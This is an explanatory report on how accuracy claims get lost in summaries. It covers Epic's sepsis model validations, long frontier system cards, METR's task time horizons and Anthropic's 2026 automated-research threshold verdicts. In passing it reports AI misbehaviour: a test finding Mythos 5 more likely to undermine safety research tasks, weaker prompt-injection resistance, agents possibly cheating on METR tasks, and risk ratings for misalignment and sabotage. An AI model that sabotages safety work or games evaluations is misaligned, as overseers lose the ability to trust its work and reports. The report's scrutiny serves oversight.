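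*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) was the first independent check. It retrospectively compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and found an AUC of 0.63. The hospital's alert threshold was a score of 6, and the study's totals imply the following breakdown.

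| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases while raising alerts on 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. In 660 of the 843 cases it caught, the patient received antibiotics in time anyway. In the other 183 cases, or one in 38 of all alerts, the alert might have given staff information they needed.

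Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures comes from different definitions of sepsis and of when it begins. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from the moment clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, accepts in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong under its own definition. But under that definition, a model scores better for flagging patients whose clinicians already suspect sepsis, when hospitals needed help finding the patients nobody suspected yet.

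*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing matters by scoring the same model in three ways on 77,582 stays at the same hospital.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
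| Before that point and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already acted. Any model would probably do somewhat worse early in a stay, when the record contains less information. But a developer could truthfully report an AUC of 0.87, and a hospital could not tell that the figure was close to useless for its purpose.

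Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also argued that their threshold was low and better suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and that customers could already see the full formula and accuracy measurements. The threshold doesn't explain the result. It was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, a higher one would have missed even more cases, and the AUC doesn't depend on any single threshold. Epic's point about tuning is stronger. But if the model needs tuning at each hospital, accuracy figures from other hospitals are a poor guide to how it will perform untuned.

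There was also evidence in the model's favour. MedCity News (2021) reports that Epic cited a preprint from University of Colorado Health, where the model was more accurate than the hospital's existing warning score. Even a mediocre model can help if the alternative is worse. Epic's nursing director also pointed to MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, where septic emergency patients got antibiotics almost an hour sooner (Healthcare IT News, *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*).

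Results also varied widely between hospitals. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside studies of the original model found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

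Conditions also changed over time. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* describes how the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within a month of its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses said there were too many. The new mix of patients may have made the model less accurate, although even accurate alerts can overwhelm a hospital in a crisis.

Individual doctors and nurses were badly placed to notice any of this. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, they see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's accuracy across a population.

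Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company now recommended training the model on each hospital's own data and was adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. Its AUCs were 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86. The original model scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, so Epic's early figures would have been about right for some hospitals.

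The new version still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so one hospital's threshold could be badly wrong for another.

The AUC also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers left out people who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them reliably. At Michigan, these people made up 30% of sepsis cases, so a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all cases. Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations were using the new version in August 2025 and more than 100 were still using the old one.

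### System cards too long to read

A different problem for readers of frontier AI companies' system cards is their length. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues count one page for OpenAI's GPT-3 card in 2020 and about 60 for its GPT-5 card in 2025 (*Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*). *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), from Workroom Productions, a site for software testers, contrasts six pages of assessment for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in June 2024 with more than 200 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, has 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Workroom Productions has its members skim a card as an exercise but warns that there is "no realistic hope" of understanding one in a few minutes.

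A longer card isn't necessarily easier to check. Khuu and colleagues went through the GPT-5 card by hand, with two annotators and a third expert who spent about ten hours in meetings agreeing on the results. They found 74 claims, which they traced to 22 requirements that OpenAI never set out as a list. Twenty-nine claims concerned one requirement, on chemical and biological risks, while only one supported the requirement that the system be fair. Other annotators might count the claims differently, but probably not enough to remove such a large imbalance. No test of the system could confirm another of the requirements, that OpenAI keep studying users' emotional dependence on it.

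Most people therefore rely on something shorter than the card, such as its executive summary, the launch announcement, a benchmark table or a review. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, condenses a card of more than 200 pages and focuses on what changed since earlier models. It suggests that confused readers ask an AI model, and includes Fable itself among the models it recommends.

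A summary of a summary can easily omit which configuration it describes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. In Fable, safeguards pass queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic suspended both models that June after a US export-control order. When Fable returned in July, users complained that it had become less capable.

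paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a developer's blog, reports that an outside benchmark soon found the explanation: the model was unchanged, but the safeguards were handing the hardest tasks to Opus. Anthropic had disclosed the mechanism at launch. What the 5% average didn't convey was that the switches were concentrated in the work for which people most wanted the stronger model.

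In September, Anthropic put the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in the same benchmark table. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards in a footnote. paddo notes that the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity, and that in Anthropic's attack tests on the new models, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. An assessment of only the main model would therefore have missed all of these attacks.

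### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal test software, very large amounts of computing, or configurations that Anthropic doesn't sell access to. Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic gave more information than either about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, meaning test questions that had leaked into the training data, although it had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

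Simula's most serious criticism concerns *regressions*, ways in which a new model is less safe than its predecessors. In tests included in the card, the UK government's AI institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Simula also found weaker protection against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input) and worse handling of conversations about self-harm. Anthropic reported these results, but Simula argues that it did so with little emphasis, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and considers the pattern industry-wide.

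The card's executive summary partly supports this. Anthropic wrote there that the models "perform similarly to our previous models" on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Two sentences later, in the same paragraph, it acknowledged regressions on suicide and self-harm. It added that updates to the instructions its claude.ai app gives the model had largely dealt with the problem. A company that builds its own product on the model doesn't automatically get those instructions, so the reassurance may not apply to its users.

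Simula's own article has a similar weakness. It gives the sevenfold increase without the underlying rates, so a reader can't tell whether the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%.

Anthropic was more direct about one change for the worse in its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It wrote in the executive summary that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low".

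Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduces the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, another LessWrong review, complains that Anthropic buried the disclosure in the card. According to the figures it cites, the safeguard affects only 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations, which it calls good. But it worries that even unaffected researchers can't tell whether a strange answer about machine learning is an ordinary mistake or the result of the safeguard, since a low average rate doesn't settle the question for any particular answer.

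## Task time horizons and the tasks people think they can delegate

A system card can run to hundreds of pages, but METR's time horizon is a single number, given in hours or minutes of skilled human work. Most people find hours easier to picture than a benchmark score, which probably helped make METR's chart famous. But people who see a figure in hours are also tempted to delegate any shorter task to the AI.

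### From timed tasks to one number

METR, which also reviews AI companies' risk reports, gets the number in five steps:

1. Assemble self-contained tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. The suite METR used for most of 2026 had about 230, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
2. Pay skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. (The ordinary average is two and a half.)
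3. Run the AI agent on every task several times, and have people review any runs in which it may have cheated.
4. Fit a curve that gives the chance of success for each task length.
5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate of their length instead.

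The curve in step 4 has this form:

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = b × log₂( h / t )

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon. The left side is the log-odds of success, and b is how far the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. When t equals h, the right side is zero, so p is 50%.

This example uses a horizon of 289 minutes and assumes, purely for illustration, that b is 0.6. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the task length for 80% success is 289 minutes halved 2.31 times, or about 58 minutes. The table repeats the calculation for other success rates and for a steeper curve.

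| Success rate | Task length if b = 0.6 | Task length if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 58 minutes | 111 minutes |
| 95% | 9.6 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 99% | 1.4 minutes | 12 minutes |

The agents in the two columns have the same 50% horizon. A person who needs 99% reliability could give one agent tasks eight times as long as they could give the other, but they can't tell from the 50% horizon which agent they have.

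The bottom row isn't reliable for a real model. METR says its data can't support a 99% estimate. That would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than the whole suite contained, and far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be faulty. If design mistakes made 2% of the tasks impossible, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### What the number does not mean

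In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author on the original time-horizon paper, listed the misreadings he kept seeing. The horizon measures how much human work an AI can replace at a 50% success rate, but some people take it to mean how long the AI can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a "four-hour" task may take an agent much less than four hours. METR also counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task.

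People also treat the number as more precise than it is. Kwa's example was Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (the 289 minutes used above). The 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, which is too wide to tell whether the model would usually succeed at a ten-hour job. METR calculates such intervals by repeatedly redrawing its tasks at random and refitting the curve, so the width mostly reflects how much the estimate depends on which tasks are in the suite. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

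Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. But Kwa thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

The third misreading is that the horizon holds for every kind of work. When METR applied its method to other kinds of tasks, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If that gap applied to Opus 4.5, its horizon would fall from 289 minutes to about three to seven. Kwa estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Even within software, a task's length doesn't always predict its difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate,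 although price should roughly track the hours involved. Kwa didn't know why the two weren't correlated.

He also warned against delegating every task shorter than the horizon. Apart from the need for higher reliability, doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can automate. An AI with twice the horizon might need help half as often, but its failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix.

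A less obvious mistake is to count the wrong person's hours. METR's professionals are new to each task, as a new hire or a freelancer would be. Suppose an engineer who knows a codebase well can fix a bug in one hour, and a newcomer would need six. The engineer will think of it as a one-hour task, well within a horizon of 289 minutes, but by METR's measure it is a six-hour task and exceeds that horizon.

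Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. In the original study, METR rated its tasks for messiness, meaning features that made them more like difficult real-world work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models are from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is out of date. The objection to the headline is still valid, because a reader whose work is messy would have learned more from that figure than from the time horizon.

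METR's staff have been saying much of this publicly. Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that "people are reading too much into the graph", a remark Thompson quotes in an article on myths about the chart.

### Handing over a task at even odds

According to METR, a 50% success rate reflects a mix of tasks that the agent always completes, tasks it never completes, and tasks it completes only some of the time. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

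This limits how much a user can gain by trying again. If every attempt were a coin toss, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With METR's split, and even odds on the mixed third, three attempts would produce a success on only 62.5% of the tasks. People who avoid all tasks near the horizon also give up many that the agent would do reliably. The horizon overstates the agent's reliability on some tasks and understates it on others of the same length, and users can't tell from the horizon which tasks are which.

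Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on how the work is checked. Suppose checking takes a fifth as long as doing the task, the checker catches every failure, and a person redoes the failed tasks from scratch. People then spend 20% of the original time on checking and 50% on redoing work, so they save 30%. If checking takes more than half as long as the task, delegation wastes time. Kwa says a proper estimate would also include the time people spend writing prompts and waiting for the AI, which METR's tests don't measure.

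If nobody checks the output, half of the results at the 50% horizon are wrong. The discussion around Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* puts the reliability needed for unsupervised commercial use at between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field. On the assumed curve with b = 0.6, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes falls to about ten minutes at 95% reliability and six seconds at 99.9%. The six-second figure is an artefact of extrapolating the curve far beyond its data, but it does show that a 50% horizon is of little use to a company that plans to send an AI's output straight to customers.

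### How far the analysis can move the result

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow, which inflated the horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. In a note that month, METR then tested how much other modelling choices matter, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes was the longest at the time.

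Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, so one of the note's tests refitted the curve as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so failures on easy tasks make it slope gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, it could fall more steeply and fit the long tasks better. The 80% horizon, however, almost doubled, to more than two hours. For deciding what to delegate, this rise is probably the more useful of the two changes.

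Other reasonable choices also lowered the 50% horizon.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use only tasks METR has kept private | Down 40% for Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for other models |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% for recent models |
| Treat no task as longer than eight hours | Down 10–15% for recent models |
| Correct for errors in the human times | Down perhaps 30% for leading models, but anything from no change to 60% is possible |

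The 40% drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks in the suite, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. The drop could mean that Opus 4.6 had seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. Because the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere, METR suspects that the result reflects how much a few tasks can move the estimate.

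Errors in the measured human completion times may matter more. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When measurements are that noisy, the tasks recorded as longest are disproportionately ones whose length METR has overestimated. A model that completes them gets credit for longer tasks than it did.

But one can't just subtract these percentages from the published horizon, because some corrections go the other way. METR ignores the time people spend on failed attempts, even though a failure after four hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. According to the March note, most reasonable choices leave the estimate inside its published interval, and task selection is a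 bigger source of uncertainty than any of them.

### Thin data and a sturdy trend

Critics had already objected that the suite had too few tasks. During 2025 the leading models' horizons were mostly between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks of that length, so one or two extra successes could noticeably shift a model's horizon. Descriptions of the tasks were also public, so a developer could train on similar ones, perhaps without meaning to. Kwa largely accepted the point about numbers, writing in January that the suite had been big enough at first but that the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. He also acknowledged that developers train models extensively on problems a program can grade, which makes it hard to build tests of that kind that don't overestimate real-world performance.

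Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which more tasks of the same kind wouldn't fix. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without that assumption, and their version more accurately predicted results left out of the fitting. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A cautious user who delegates a 5-minute task instead of a 25-minute one may also gain almost no reliability.

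Kwa argues in the study's defence that METR designed it to measure a trend, and that the main result was the long-run growth rate, with horizons doubling every six to seven months, rather than the exact horizon of any one model. Errors that would ruin a single estimate can have little effect on that rate. If every horizon on the chart were twice as long as it should be, halving them all would lower the line without changing its slope. The tasks also span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so moderate errors at either end barely change the slope.

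ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports him. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either, and they note that fitting the curves doesn't involve the release dates.

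If a forecaster assumes that horizons double every four months, a 2.3-fold error moves the date at which AI reaches a given task length by about five months. But for someone deciding whether to delegate a two-hour task this afternoon, the same error may be the difference between a task well inside the horizon and one beyond it.

Kwa himself reports one weak point in the defence. His colleague Tom Cunningham noticed that most of the longer tasks had no measured human times. If METR's estimates for those tasks are consistently too high or too low, the error affects new models more than old ones and does change the slope, so METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises a similar possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

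### When models outgrow the tests

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. When a model passes nearly every task, its few failures give little evidence of where its success rate drops to 50% as tasks get longer, so that estimate depends more on the assumed shape of the curve.

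Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive, because timing one person on a week-long task means paying a professional for a week. They are also harder to define, since most projects that take people months involve colleagues, and METR's tasks had always been self-contained. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager, or could do the job with no feedback. He says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks included back-and-forth with a person.

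METR published a new version of the chart in November 2026 in the update by Kinniment and colleagues. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's article on the update, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the new tasks, models had to design tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A model can improve very quickly at programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers during training, but it is unclear how much of that improvement carries over to work that only a person can judge.

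Time horizons have continued to grow on tasks with checkable answers. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a 40-hour horizon would reach 167 hours (a month of work) in between seven and eight months. Kwa's paper had projected that milestone for 2030. Faisal's headline is also an example of a summary losing its conditions, because it omits the success rate.

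Data from inside AI companies suggest that the horizon is much shorter in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons at 80% success with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI. For the same models, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These figures imply that the companies' 80% horizons were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

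Naam converts the METR-style horizons in this comparison from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than using METR's own measurements. The conversion could be well off for the newest models. Some everyday requests at a company may also have been impossible to complete as written, which would shorten the internal horizons unfairly. But even if the conversion made the METR-style horizons ten times too long, the corrected figures would still be more than three times the companies' own.

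## Capability thresholds reported as crossed or not crossed

A time horizon at least gives readers a number, but a developer's report on a capability threshold usually gives them one sentence saying that the model has reached the threshold, that it hasn't, or that the risk is low. The best-documented case is a series of statements Anthropic made in 2026 about how much AI was speeding up its own research. METR read both the private and public versions of Anthropic's reasoning and published its own view, so outsiders can partly reconstruct how Anthropic arrived at those statements.

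### The parts of a verdict

A developer has to settle five things before it can publish a verdict, and information can drop out at each of them:

1. the wording of the threshold;
2. the indicators, which are measurements that stand in for that wording;
3. the estimate drawn from the indicators, with its uncertainty;
4. the decision rule that turns the estimate into a yes or a no;
5. the published sentence.

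Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes a threshold for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, weapons development and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates this capability only in AI research, partly because it is easier to assess there. So a verdict of "not crossed" leaves out most of the fields the threshold covers.

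Anthropic counts the threshold as met in either of two situations. The first is full substitution, in which its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

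Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough, because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress.

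Nobody can measure "overall AI capabilities" directly, so Anthropic uses indicators, and these can disagree. Its August report covers an unreleased model called Model 2. The blogger thezvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, a large jump from 50.3% for Mythos 5. But on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of normal progress. thezvi guesses that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic built it for internal work and didn't work on its general skills. A reader who saw only the first result would think Model 2 a much bigger advance than a reader who saw only the second.

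Suppose a threshold is set at twice the baseline rate of progress. Analysts use an indicator to estimate progress at 1.97 times the baseline, but they think the true figure is equally likely to be anywhere from 1.47 to 2.47. The chance that it exceeds 2 is then 47%. Whether they report the threshold as crossed depends on a rule that readers rarely see.

| Decision rule | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | Not crossed |
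| Crossed only if the chance of exceeding 2 is at least 95% | Not crossed |
| Treated as crossed unless the chance of exceeding 2 is below 5% | Crossed |
| Crossed if the analysts expect coming models to bring the rate to 2 | Crossed, if they expect even a small further rise |

The evidence is the same in every row. A reader who is told only "not crossed" can't tell whether the analysts thought the chance of a crossing was 47% or 1%. Anthropic's policy allows the company to act on what it observes or expects, but gives no probability for either.

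OpenAI and Google DeepMind have worded their verdicts differently. In its 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Customers can learn from this verdict which safeguards apply, but not whether the model has the dangerous ability. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels", and in 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Readers of that verdict learn roughly how close the model is to the critical level, which they couldn't learn from "crossed" or "not crossed" alone. Anthropic has no such intermediate level for automated research, although it wrote in its policy that adding earlier or more easily measured ones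 might be sensible.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the version of this threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like, so it also published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

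The 186-page August Risk Report, published on the 14th, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. Most of the press coverage focused on the company's rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that this rating rose from "very low" to "low". On automated research, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

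According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, by the consultant Brinsa (2026), the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In the policy's example, doubling the rate turns a ninefold yearly improvement into an 81-fold one, while a speed-up of 1.97 gives about 76-fold. It is hard to imagine benchmarks that could distinguish the two results.

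In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time", though not probable. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR, like those at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

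The two organisations roughly agreed about the facts, and "less than a factor of 2" was a fair statement of Anthropic's best guess. Anthropic also told the public that its models had been "a key factor" in the faster trends continuing to mid-July. But it left out that the company itself found a crossing plausible, which would have taken only one clause to say and was probably the most useful information in the assessment for anyone deciding how soon to prepare.

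One-word ratings are also hard to track. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the report on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the automated-research risk as staying at "low", though with less confidence because the best task-based tests had saturated. But METR described the February rating as "very low". Either the blog missed a change or the rating had moved between the two reports, and the word "low" doesn't show which.

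### Met on 10 November, by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its next assessments of the threshold appeared in the prospectus. Zinner compared three versions. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic also removed a line stating that it hadn't designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

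This is almost certainly the same threshold that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed in July, because the policy has only one threshold for automated research, and METR's figure of 1.97 matters only if that threshold is two. The phrase "early warning" may go back to October 2024, when Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI research and described such abilities as a possible early warning sign for automation in other fields. Between August and November the threshold stayed the same, but the evidence changed, and Anthropic went from reporting what it had observed to reporting what it expected.

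Part of the new evidence came from a small METR team, which spent 12 August to 29 October examining Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewing roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Brinsa and Lorica, 2026) reports how much this figure depends on the analysis.

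| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| AECI scores, main analysis | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| AECI scores, other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Staff polls on their own speed with the best internal model | About 12 |

The last row shows why the wording of a threshold matters. Staff voted in these polls with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Even if the 12 were exact, it would measure how fast people get through their own work, and the policy excludes that kind of doubling. For example, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still have to wait for a training run.

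METR's "twice as fast" and the policy's "double" use different baselines. METR compared October 2026 with the preceding period at Anthropic, part of which was relatively slow, so the increase may look larger than it was. The policy calls for a comparison with the fastest extended progress the company has observed without significant help from AI, which could be a stricter test. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI.

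Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, didn't think the baseline made much difference. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concluded from the public version of the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, though only on the basis of expectation. A reader can accept all of METR's figures and agree with either Cotra or Anthropic, because the policy doesn't specify how sure the company has to be.

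There is a good argument for letting a company decide based on what it expects. Anthropic noted in the filing that much of the evidence is "derived from lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is months old, and the models may be doing more of the next round of research. A company that waits until the trend is unmistakable will apply its precautions late.

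Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if the details would help competitors go faster, publishing them could worsen the danger that the threshold exists to catch. But Zinner points out that forecasts for future models were among the things METR couldn't communicate, and the November verdict depends on such forecasts. Anthropic also didn't state in the filing which models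 it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, a day before the filing. In the system card, the company wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about the company's pace across models. But someone who read only the card, where people normally look for this information, would have concluded that the threshold had not been crossed.

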